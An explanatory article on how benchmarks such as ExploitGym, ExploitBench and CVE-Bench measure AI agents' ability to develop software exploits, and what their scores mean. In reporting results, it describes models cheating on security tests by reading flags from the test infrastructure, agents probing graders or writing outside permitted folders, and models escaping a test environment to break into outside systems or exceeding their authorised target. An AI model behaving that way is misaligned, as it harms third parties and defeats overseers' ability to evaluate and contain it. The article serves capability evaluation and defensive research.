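# Autonomous exploit development by AI agents: how benchmarks test it and what the results say about real devices

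## What an exploitation test consists of

An exploitation test measures whether an AI agent can turn a flaw in a computer system into a working attack. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command until it reaches its goal or a set limit. The software that supplies the model's tools, prompts and memory is called the scaffold. University groups, AI companies and government institutes have built these tests since about 2023 to learn how much a model could help an attacker. Defenders want the same skill for checking their own systems.

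### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone could use to break its security. It may do no harm for years; a program that mishandles very long file names works normally until someone gives it one. A proof of vulnerability is an input that triggers the flaw, often by crashing the program, without giving the attacker anything more. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw to gain something, such as the ability to run the attacker's own code or read a protected file. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the difficulty to getting from a crash to an exploit, because the attacker has to reason precisely about how a running program arranges its memory and usually has to gain control in several steps. Some crashes can't be turned into exploits, however skilled the attacker is.

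A stolen password or a faulty web page may let an attacker into a system, but often only as a user with few permissions. Gaining greater permissions from there is called privilege escalation. On Linux and similar systems, the highest level is root, the account with full administrative rights, which can read any ordinary file and change almost any setting. If a test gives the agent an ordinary account and the agent becomes root, that is evidence that it can escalate privileges, but not that it could have broken in from outside.

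Modern systems also have mitigations, built-in defences that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. One common mitigation places a program's code and data at random memory addresses each time it starts, so that an attacker cannot know in advance where they are. Another puts a secret value next to sensitive data and halts the program if the value changes. A test designer can usually switch such defences on or off, and what a success means depends heavily on that choice.

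Security workers also distinguish known vulnerabilities, which someone has already published, usually with a fix, from zero-days, which the maker does not yet know about. Known vulnerabilities get less attention but remain useful to attackers because many machines run old software. *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023), drawing on an earlier interview study, reports that professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems, spend most of their time on known flaws and careless settings and seldom have time to look for new flaws.

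Many computers are embedded systems, which are built into a device such as a television, router or industrial controller to do a fixed job. The software that the maker ships inside the device is called firmware. Testing attacks on physical devices is awkward because someone has to buy each device, connect it and restore it when an attempt stops it from working. Researchers therefore often use an emulator, a program that imitates one machine's hardware on another machine. Running a device's firmware on an ordinary computer in this way is called rehosting. The imitation is seldom complete, so an attack that succeeds on a rehosted device may not work on the real one.

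### Six parts, in one invented task

Many tests are modeled on capture the flag (CTF), a security exercise that dates back to the DEF CON hacker conference in 1993. The player proves success by retrieving a secret string, the flag. Suppose a CTF task called Overdue is set on a Linux machine in a public library, where a small program prints loan receipts. The program runs with root privileges and mishandles certain book titles. The flag is in a file that only root can read.

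The designer first has to choose the starting access, which is the access the agent has to the target before the test begins. In Overdue, the agent gets an ordinary account, like one a front-desk librarian might have. If it had only the machine's network address, it would also have to break in, so capturing the same flag would require a longer attack.

The designer also decides how much to tell the agent about the flaw. Overdue comes with a two-sentence description and one book title that crashes the receipt program, so the agent starts from a proof of vulnerability. The designer could add the program's source code, or withhold everything and leave the agent to discover that the flaw is in the receipt program.

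Overdue gives the agent a command line, a debugger for watching the program run, and Python, but no internet connection. Some tests supply much more specialised software, which may carry out part of the attack by itself.

The target is the machine together with its settings and mitigations. Overdue runs in a container, a sealed-off environment that shares the core of the host computer's operating system, and the designer has turned off address randomisation. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, gives stronger separation. Happe and colleagues chose virtual machines so that a test could include flaws in the operating system's core without endangering the host computer.

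The budget limits commands, time, money or attempts. Overdue allows two hours and a single attempt. The number of attempts can change a score considerably. If an agent solves a task once in ten tries on average, its single-attempt score is 10%, but its chance of at least one success in twelve independent tries is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Some documents use both measures. OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which sets out the model's abilities and risks, used the twelve-attempt measure for professional-level CTF tasks and the single-attempt measure for a set of web flaws.

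The last part of the test is the grader, the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Overdue's grader is a short program that compares the submitted string with a flag generated anew for each run, so the answer cannot have been in the agent's training data. The comparison is quick and leaves little room for dispute, but it shows only that the agent obtained the string. If the designer had left root's password in a log file, the agent could have passed without attacking the receipt program. Something similar happened in one of OpenAI's simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to recover a password by exploiting a fault in a server's encryption, but it got the password from a logging service that the designers had overlooked. After they closed that route, it found the intended fault.

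Graders can also reject correct answers. In its April 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warned that some scores might not match earlier ones because it had found a grader doing this.

### The first benchmarks, 2023 to 2025

The Linux benchmark of Happe and colleagues is an early test of privilege escalation alone. It has twelve virtual machines, each secure except for one planted configuration mistake, such as a badly chosen root password or a maintenance job that an ordinary user can tamper with. The researchers left out flaws in the Linux kernel because exploits for them tend to destabilise the machine and because existing tools already covered them. An agent could therefore become root without the more demanding work of building an exploit from a memory error.

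In the version of the study accepted in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo solved 33% of the machines unaided. It solved 66% when it kept a running summary of what it had learned, and 83% when it also got a one-line hint about the kind of weakness. Two conventional automated tools solved 8% and 16%. One human professional, with seven years' experience and roughly five minutes per machine, solved 75%. With twelve machines, each success moves the score by about eight points, so the similarity between the human's score and the model's best scores should not carry much weight. The model's lead over the conventional tools looks more reliable.

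CTF collections came next. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) built *NYU CTF Bench* from 568 challenges in New York University's annual student competition, keeping the 200 that they could still run and solve. The model gets a description and the files that a human contestant would have had, but not the flag. The tasks cover six categories, including cryptography, digital forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The two categories closest to exploit development are attacks on compiled programs, with 39 tasks, and web attacks, with 19, which together make up under a third of the set. A total score on a CTF collection therefore measures a lot of puzzle-solving as well as exploitation.

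*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions and measures each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The researchers tested eight models, and without guidance none solved a task that had taken the first human team longer than 11 minutes. To measure progress even when a model didn't find the flag, they also divided each task into a sequence of questions, such as which file holds the leaked credentials, and gave partial credit for correct answers.

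*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) made real software the target. It collects 40 flaws in free web applications, including shop systems, a mail server and add-ons for the publishing software WordPress. All 40 were added to the US government's public vulnerability database over six weeks in 2024, with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. Rebuilding one vulnerable application and reproducing its exploit took 5 to 24 hours of human work. The grader counts an attack as successful if it causes any of eight kinds of damage, such as a changed database, an unauthorised administrator login or an ordinary user with raised privileges. In most cases there is no flag to find.

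The conditions of three of these benchmarks differ in nearly every part:

| Part of the test | Happe and colleagues (Linux) | Zhang and colleagues (Cybench) | Zhu and colleagues (CVE-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Ordinary account on the machine | Local files, a network connection to a server, or both | Web address of the application |
| Information about the flaw | None, or a one-line hint | Task description, sometimes with source code | None, or the published description |
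| Tools | Run a command; try a password | Linux command line with security software | Depends on the scaffold |
| Target | Virtual machine with one planted weakness | Contest challenge in containers | Real web application in containers |
| Budget | 60 steps | 15 steps by default | 30 steps, one or five attempts |
| Grader | Did the agent become root? | Does the flag match? | Did any of eight kinds of damage occur? |

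The best agent on CVE-Bench, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, exploited up to 13% of the flaws, but the paper is not quite consistent about whether agents had a description of the flaw. Its results section reports 13% without a description and 25% with one, while its introduction reports 13% with a description. Either way, the agents failed to exploit most of the flaws. The "zero-day" label for the harder setting can mislead, because every flaw was already public and the researchers only withheld the description from the agent.

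The scaffold made a large difference. An agent that the Cybench team had designed for CTF tasks reached only 2.5% in five attempts, even with descriptions of the flaws. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its design, which suited a single clear goal, while the web applications required a lot of exploration. Another agent was given the description of a flaw in a payroll program but, after trying several other approaches, gained administrator access through a different, easier flaw in the login form. The grader checks for damage regardless of which flaw caused it, so a break-in like this counts as a success.

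### What the scores look like now

These early results are all out of date. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 Cybench tasks, and the model solved every task on every run. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark is no longer informative enough about frontier models. In February 2026, less than a year after CVE-Bench appeared, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on it. That score covers 34 of the 40 tasks, and the agent had neither a description of the flaw nor the application's source code. OpenAI used version 1.0 of the benchmark. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on agents that revise their own scaffolds, uses version 2.1, so the two sets of scores may not be directly comparable.

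By September 2026 models were reaching top scores even on harder, private test sets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, reports that OpenAI's model averaged 100% on individual tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The same evaluation found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning systems with their defences properly in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) nonetheless rated the model "Critical", a level of cyber capability that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI judges that, with the right tools and access, the model can find new flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

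A perfect score on a set of tasks can therefore leave real doubt about what the agent would do elsewhere, and people who build and read these tests disagree about what they should measure. Some consider a captured flag on real software good evidence of ability, because the agent could not normally have reached it without a working attack. Others say evaluators must grade progress in stages and with defences on, because a pass or fail on a weakened target doesn't show how far the agent got or what would have stopped it. Still others argue that a prepared target removes much of the work, because someone has already chosen the flaw, obtained the right version of the software and got it running.

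## The view that captured flags on real software show real ability

People who trust captured flags argue that an agent can pass a well-built exploitation test only by producing a working attack, whereas it can fail because it runs out of time, refuses the task or misuses a tool. If the target is also real, widely used software, an agent that passes has done what evaluators worry about, so they don't have to infer that ability from its score on an easier exercise.

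The largest test built on this idea is ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026. It has 898 tasks, all based on flaws in real software. Of the earlier benchmarks they compare it with, those that include exploitation have at most 200 tasks. To succeed, an agent must run code with rights that the system's security rules should deny it. The researchers chose this goal because an attacker who achieves it can then steal secrets or take over the machine's resources.

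The project brought together two groups with the same plan, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). One group, at the University of California, Berkeley, had already built CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 tasks on analysing known flaws. The other, at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, had started on a prototype after talks with researchers from Google. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the paper's co-authors. Wang and colleagues say that the academics developed the design and methods, while the companies commented on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

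### How ExploitGym works

Of the 898 tasks, 520 concern userspace software, meaning ordinary programs that run outside the kernel, the core of the operating system. These come from 161 projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 concern V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The remaining 193 concern the Linux kernel, which Happe and colleagues had left out of their test. Automated services found many of the flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of odd inputs and recording what crashed. Developers had fixed every flaw before the researchers added it to the set.

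The agent starts with a lot of help: the program's source code, the compiled program, a short description of the flaw and a proof of vulnerability, which shows how to trigger it. By default it does not get the patch, which would show exactly what the developers repaired. It works in one container and attacks a target in another, which it can reach only through the entry point the test allows. Within the time limit, it can probe the target repeatedly and reset it to a clean state. It can download ordinary software packages, but a filter blocks the rest of the internet, partly to stop it from looking up a solution.

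Each target holds a freshly generated flag that no permitted action can reach. In the userspace tasks, the vulnerable program runs with almost no privileges, and only a separate helper with root privileges can read the flag. The agent can use the helper only after making the vulnerable program run code the agent chose. The researchers left out userspace programs that let anyone run commands by design, since an agent could have collected those flags without exploiting anything. The V8 tasks work similarly, and the researchers removed built-in functions that would have let a script read files directly. In the kernel tasks, the agent starts as a restricted process inside a virtual machine. It has to break out of its sandbox through the kernel, because becoming root inside the sandbox is not enough to read the flag.

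ExploitGym counts a run as a success only if the agent captures the flag and a second AI agent, the judge, accepts the exploit. The judge reads the exploit and the full record of the run to decide whether the attack used the flaw in the task. It rejects attacks that used an unrelated flaw or reproduced a published exploit. The CVE-Bench agent that got into a payroll program through its login form would have failed the judge's check.

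*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives good evidence that captured flags need checking. It audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the flag from the test infrastructure's files. Warnings reduced the cheating, but eight models still passed by cheating under the strongest warning. The models in this study could search the web, which ExploitGym's filter is meant to prevent, so the cheating rate may not apply to ExploitGym.

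A filter is not a complete answer either. Decipher reports that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym without their usual safeguards got out of the test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then built an evaluation to see whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the new model in none.

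### The scores in May 2026 and since

Wang and colleagues tested seven models for two hours per task, each in the scaffold its maker recommends or a comparable one. They turned off the main defences on the targets, and special access programmes let them turn off the companies' safety filters as well. They then reran the successful tasks with the defences on, and the last column below shows those results.

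| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Userspace | V8 | Kernel | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 107 | 38 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
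| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 17.5% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 in 13.4%. Both models succeeded on 91 tasks, while only Mythos Preview succeeded on another 56 and only GPT-5.5 on another 26. Together, all seven models solved 190 tasks, or 21% of the set, so an attacker who could use several models would have had a somewhat better chance than any single score suggests. Costs were modest, with GPT-5.5's runs averaging an estimated $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 for the full set and roughly $260 per success.

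The comparison between the two leaders is not perfectly even, because Anthropic collaborated on the Mythos Preview runs and that model got a file of instructions that the others did not have.

Agents sometimes had to go far beyond their starting point. In one V8 run, GPT-5.4 received a five-line proof of vulnerability that crashed only a debug build of V8. On the normal build, the same input produced a harmless error message. The agent identified the underlying bug, found a way to exploit it on the normal build, ran its own code and captured the flag. The bug report dated from October 2025, after the end of GPT-5.4's training data, so the model could not have memorized it. People who trust flags probably have cases like this in mind.

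Wang and colleagues give special weight to the kernel tasks, where only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had more than one success. The kernel's memory layout is hard to predict because many processes share it, and many kernel flaws depend on the timing of events the attacker cannot fully control. A small change in version or settings can alter the kernel's behaviour enough that an exploit has to be tailored to each build, and a crash leaves the attacker little information to learn from. Even a few successes therefore suggest that a model can do more than apply standard tools to a self-contained program. GPT-5.5 also moves ahead of Mythos Preview on these tasks, with 22 successes to 12.

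Those kernel results warrant some caution because part of the kernel set comes from kernelCTF, a Google programme to which people submit working exploits with detailed explanations. Those tasks are certainly solvable, but they are also the ones whose solutions a model is most likely to have seen in training. The judge is supposed to reject copies of public exploits, but it would have a harder time spotting a model that had learned the general approach and written its own version.

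The May scores are already out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (in a version with fewer safeguards) and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a specialised security model in November. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber网络安全模型* (2026), gives OpenAI's figures as 48.5% for that model and 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber.

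Smaller developers are also scoring higher. A model that the security team MopMonk AI built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 211 tasks, according to a Chinese trade-press article, 机器之心's *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026). Mythos Preview solved fewer in May. The article gives the score as 24.3%, which implies a set of about 868 tasks rather than 898.

The later percentages are not strictly comparable with the first ones. OpenAI reported in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), an August announcement about its security models, that it now runs ExploitGym on a new internal implementation. It also removed a six-hour time limit for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, although it says both models are fast enough for this to make little difference. Even so, a rise from 17.5% to 48.5% in six months is too large to attribute to these changes alone without some evidence that they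 had that much effect.

### Flags won through a different flaw

A flag shows that an attack worked, but not which flaw it used. In May, 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 flags and 90 of GPT-5.5's 210 came from attacks that did not use the flaw in the task. GPT-5.5 was 16 tasks behind Mythos Preview when all flags are counted, but 37 behind when only attacks that used the task's flaw are counted. Flag counts therefore quite often give the wrong answer about whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw.

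Wang and colleagues reply that the gap is a sign of capability. They read records of the runs by hand and found that the agent had usually come across a nearby, more powerful flaw while studying the one it was given, and had switched to it. More rarely, the agent decided that the given flaw could not be exploited and looked for a new one elsewhere in the program, either by reading the source code or, in a few runs, by feeding the program automatically generated inputs. In both cases, the agent found a flaw as well as exploiting it, which is more than the task required.

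They nonetheless use the stricter count as their main measure. Real programs often contain several flaws, some much easier to exploit than the intended one, so a flag count would mix tasks of very different difficulty. A defender deciding how urgently to fix a particular flaw also needs a result for that flaw alone.

The reply is convincing where the agent found the other flaw during the run. It is weaker where the agent already knew about the flaw, which is possible because the targets are old versions of software whose other flaws may also be public. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes an example from ExploitBench, a separate benchmark of V8 flaws. The model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published one and used that to run its own code. OpenAI concluded that exposure to old flaws may have inflated the model's score.

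OpenAI therefore also tested GPT-6 Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after its training data ended. The model scored 39.0%. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before, so it could not have remembered them. Agents do, then, find new flaws during a task as well as fall back on ones they remember, but Wang and colleagues do not say how many of the 69 and 90 unintended flags came from each kind of flaw.

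These findings depend on the judge being right. To check it, two of the researchers independently labelled 59 runs that had captured a flag, and set aside one on which both were unsure. They found that 30 of the other 58 had used the intended flaw and 28 had not. A judge running on GPT-5.5 matched their labels on all 58. A judge running on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56, and both times it was wrong, it had accepted an attack that used an unrelated flaw.

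For five of the seven models, both judges scored all 313 captured flags. They agreed on 294, and people settled the rest. For Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, however, the researchers used only the Claude judge, the only judge that made mistakes in the audit, where it wrongly accepted 2 of 28 attacks (about 7%). At that rate, around five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong. Even if the true rate were three times as high, the model would keep about 138 successes and stay ahead of GPT-5.5. The audit was small and not done by outsiders, but errors of this size would not change the main result.

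### What happened with defences on

More seriously, the May scores come from targets with important defences switched off. For userspace programs, the researchers could turn off random memory addresses and the secret check values. For V8, they could turn off random addresses and the heap sandbox, which is meant to confine damage from a memory error to one region. For the kernel, they could change the settings for random addresses and for a feature that gives ordinary users access to more of the kernel's code. Most real attackers would face at least some of these obstacles.

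When the researchers turned the defences on and reran the successful tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. GPT-5.4 succeeded again on 3, and the other four models on none. Across all models, successes fell from 369 to 69, a drop of about four in five. GPT-5.4's attack on V8 from the five-line input was among those that stopped working.

Both models lost a larger share of their successes on some targets than on others. Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 successes on V8 but only 25 of 107 on userspace programs. GPT-5.5 kept 8 of 22 on the kernel but only 3 of 27 on V8. These numbers are too small to rank the defences reliably by strength.

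Supporters and critics of flag-based tests can both use this result. Wang and colleagues conclude that standard defences remain effective but are probably not enough by themselves, since the two best models got past them dozens of times. A critic can answer that 45 successes are 5% of the full set, and that the headline score of 157 is a poor guide to what would happen on a system with its defences in place.

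An agent that solves a task once will not always solve it again, even if the target has not changed. Wang and colleagues report no matching rerun with defences off, so some of the successes lost in the rerun with defences on may be due to chance. That would make the defences look stronger than they are. On the other hand, the rerun included only the defences listed above, and the V8 target is the engine alone, without the further layers of protection in a complete browser.

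Later evidence makes it harder to argue that agents depend on weakened targets, but does not settle the question. OpenAI reports that in expert-led assessments GPT-6 Astra, without its production safeguards, used previously unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers and built privilege-escalation exploits for hardened operating systems. Irregular tested the same model and found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two evaluations may have differed in their targets or in how much the experts contributed, but the published summaries are too brief to tell. In August, OpenAI described ExploitBench as harder than ExploitGym because it leaves more defences on and gives the agent less information. OpenAI's rising ExploitGym scores should therefore not be read as scores against fully defended software.

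### What a failure means

The case for flags is about successes, and ExploitGym's failures are much harder to interpret because some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task, because producing them would have been extremely difficult. They note that this limits how many solutions a model could have memorised, but it also means that nobody knows the highest possible score. If only half of the tasks were solvable, for example, Mythos Preview's 17.5% would be 35% of the solvable tasks.

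Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a flaw could not be exploited. Stopping early helps explain why Opus 4.7 had fewer successes than the older Opus 4.6. The two models were wrong whenever another model exploited the flaw, but they may have been right on tasks that no model solved. Refusals also lowered some scores. GPT-5.4 refused 36 times and GLM-5.1 refused 23 times, even though the companies' filters were off.

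Each model also had only one run per task, with one set of instructions and no specialised tools for exploit development. More runs would probably have raised the scores, and so would more time, since Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours. The May figures are therefore best read as a lower bound on what these models could do under the test's conditions.

ExploitGym covers a narrower range of targets than "real software" might suggest. It has no tasks on Windows, iPhones or Android phones, or on the applications that run on them. An agent's success against the Linux kernel in a virtual machine may help predict its chances against another system, but the benchmark does not test that.

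The score also does not record how close an unsuccessful agent came. An agent that manages to read and change a program's memory but cannot run its own code gets the same zero as one that gives up after five minutes. ExploitBench does give credit for the steps in between.

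## The view that exploitation must be graded in stages with defences on

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) argue that evaluators need to distinguish an agent that narrowly misses a working attack from one that fails early. An attacker usually takes control of a program gradually, and each step requires a different skill. Lee and Brumley also object to switching off defences, because this changes the skill that the test measures.

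Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works at the security company Bugcrowd. All 41 tasks in their benchmark concern flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine that ExploitGym also targets. Bugcrowd says V8 was chosen because it is widely used, in Chrome and in a lot of server software, and because its layered defences resemble those of other valuable targets. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the version of V8 then in use, so the tasks resemble paid work.

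### Sixteen flags in five tiers

In ExploitBench, a flag is a record of one ability the agent has demonstrated, not a secret string. The 16 flags fall into five tiers, from 5 (lowest) to 1 (highest).

| Tier | Flags | What the agent has to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Its input makes V8 run the function, and the exact lines, that the developers later repaired |
| 4 | 3 | Its input makes the flawed version misbehave or crash where the repaired version does not |
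| 3 | 4 | It can locate V8's objects in memory, forge a false one, and read and write memory inside the sandbox |
| 2 | 5 | It can read and write memory anywhere in the program, and find three regions of memory that the operating system places at random addresses |
| 1 | 2 | It can redirect the program to an address it did not know in advance, and run its own code |

V8's heap sandbox, which confines memory damage to one region, separates tier 3 from tier 2. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), an account by Anthropic staff, says that an attacker who escapes the sandbox and runs code in a browser has roughly taken over a whole tab.

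The flags do not mark equal steps. An agent that earns every flag available inside the sandbox has 9 of the 16, or 56%, and still can't access the rest of the program. Agents also don't always reach the tiers in order. Lee and Brumley write that each tier enables the next, but in one run Mythos Preview read and wrote memory inside the sandbox before it had produced a crash. Flaws in V8's compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code, often make it produce wrong code without crashing. The tiers therefore work better as five separate measurements than as a sequence that every attack must follow.

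### How the grader checks a flag

For tier 5, a standard code-coverage tool records which lines of V8 run when given the agent's input. For tier 4, the grader runs the input on both the vulnerable and patched versions and compares the results. An input that crashes both gets no credit, because the crash probably has a cause other than the patched bug.

For tiers 3 and 2, the grader sets random challenges. To test whether the agent can read memory outside the sandbox, for example, it puts a random number there and checks whether the agent's code returns that number. It does this in three rounds, each with new random values and a different memory layout, and gives credit only if the code passes all three. In a similar test for running code, the agent has to change a property of the running program to a new random value, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do.

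The grading uses no language model, so the same submission with the same random settings always gets the same result. Lee and Brumley consider model judges biased and inaccurate. They also point out that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks, and an inconsistent grader would add noise to that training.

The design excludes several kinds of false success. An agent gets no credit for claiming success, printing the expected answer or imitating a crash signal. It cannot read the grader's secrets from disk. It can alter its own copy of V8, but the grader uses an untouched one. Hard-coding a memory address also fails, because the address changes between rounds. A check of 615 runs found 429 submissions with hard-coded addresses, none of which received credit. It also found 21 cases in which an agent probed the grader, sought extra rights or tried to write outside its permitted folder,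 again without gaining credit.

The check covers only 615 of the main experiment's 1,107 runs, and Lee and Brumley do not explain why. The five models not made by Anthropic had exactly 615 runs, so the published counts may leave out Mythos Preview.

The grader also has a gap at the highest stage. Lee and Brumley say they designed their checks to be tied to the intended flaw, but the grader apparently accepted an attack in which GPT-6 Astra used a flaw it remembered instead of the intended one, since OpenAI cites that attack as a reason the score may be inflated. ExploitGym's judge does check for this substitution.

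### What nine models did in May 2026

For each flaw, the agent received V8's source code, a short description and the developers' fix, but no proof of vulnerability. ExploitGym by default supplies the proof and withholds the fix. A real attacker would often have the fix, and Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, point out that a published fix is a guide to the flaw.

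Lee and Brumley tested nine models, eight of them publicly available, with V8's defences on. Every model used the same scaffold and had three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of thinking plus one tool call. They limited turns rather than time or money because companies' prices and response speeds differ widely, and a slow connection doesn't reflect a model's skill. Agents could submit code for grading as often as they liked and kept every flag they earned. For five of the models, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model earned at least one flag of each kind in any of its three runs.

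| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Redirected the program | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

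The eight public models differed widely in how far they got, but all of them would score zero if code execution were the only pass mark, while Mythos Preview would score 18. Five of the eight gained some control inside the sandbox. On one flaw, GPT-5.5 earned 15 of the 16 flags in a single run, and it later earned the last one in OpenAI's own scaffold. Haiku 4.5 never got beyond triggering a flaw.

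Counting a crash as success, as many earlier benchmarks do, would also understate the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview triggered 37 flaws and GPT-5.5 triggered 27, but Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox 21 times and GPT-5.5 only twice. The research group Epoch AI describes a similar problem with the tests first used to compare the two models. Both scored so close to the maximum that Mythos Preview's large advantage in exploit development was hard to see.

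The sandbox was an obstacle for Mythos Preview too. The model gained control inside the sandbox on 35 flaws but got out on only 21, its largest drop between any two tiers. Lee and Brumley write that the model met no boundary on the ladder, but they base this on the 21 flaws where it got out. Mythos Preview's runs averaged $204 each, against $51 for GPT-5.5 and 81 cents for Haiku 4.5.

ExploitGym's pass-or-fail results on V8 give a rough indication of how much of the gap between the two leading models comes from grading in stages and how much from leaving the defences on. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 38 successes to 27 with defences off and by 17 to 3 with them on. A pass-or-fail test can therefore separate these models quite well if the defences stay on. Grading in stages is more useful for the weaker models, which would otherwise all score zero.

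The stages also showed how far models got with different kinds of flaw. Public models got furthest with flaws in WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in a browser, where V8 mistakes one type of data for another. An agent can work through such a flaw in a fairly small part of the code. Compiler flaws require following a program through several rounds of optimisation, and no public model used one to gain control inside the sandbox. Mythos Preview's 18 full successes were six WebAssembly flaws, three compiler-related ones and nine from an older group, so its success depended much less on the kind of flaw.

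### Does a stopping point show a limit?

Lee and Brumley conclude that the public models stalled because their reasoning was limited, and that more turns would not have helped much. Their main evidence is that failed runs ended with very different amounts of the 300-turn budget left. They also say that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but their own figures don't support this. When Mythos Preview succeeded, it typically had its first control inside the sandbox within about 40 turns, could read and write there by turn 60, and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200.

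Runs that end early are also weak evidence that more turns wouldn't help, because agents often give up. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) gave two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, up to 2,000 turns on the same 41 flaws. When the agents could choose when to stop, they stopped before the limit in more than 90% of runs. When the scaffold made them continue, DeepSeek's average rose from 3.07 flags per flaw to 4.90, and MiMo's from 3.02 to 5.39.

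The largest gain came on the 21 flaws where Mythos Preview had run its own code at least once, counting runs with extra prompting. In the most successful setup, MiMo earned 67.0% of the available flags for these flaws over three runs, compared with 32.4% when it chose when to stop. An agent confined to the sandbox can't score above 56%, so MiMo must have escaped the sandbox on some of these flaws. Its score was also higher than the 58.6% that Kang and colleagues calculate for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns per run.

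The agents sometimes underestimated what they could do. After concluding that an ability was impossible to gain, DeepSeek gained it later in the same run 10.6% of the time, and MiMo 13.7% of the time.

Persistence had diminishing returns, though. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 flags between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. It also improved less on the 20 flaws that Mythos Preview had not fully exploited. So Lee and Brumley are probably right that ability is part of the barrier, but stopping a run at 300 turns, or when the agent decides to quit, is a poor way to measure that ability. The same problem appears with GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model. On the 20 more recent V8 flaws that OpenAI collected, it scored 5.5% under a 300-turn limit and 11.5% in a test where it hit fewer limits.

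### Results since May

Lee and Brumley's finding that public models could not reliably escape the sandbox was out of date within four months. In September 2026, OpenAI reported ExploitBench scores of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 70% for Claude Opus 5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. These figures combine five attempts at each flaw, while those in the May table combine three. Running code is one of the 16 flags, so a perfect score means Astra ran its own code against all 41 targets at least once.

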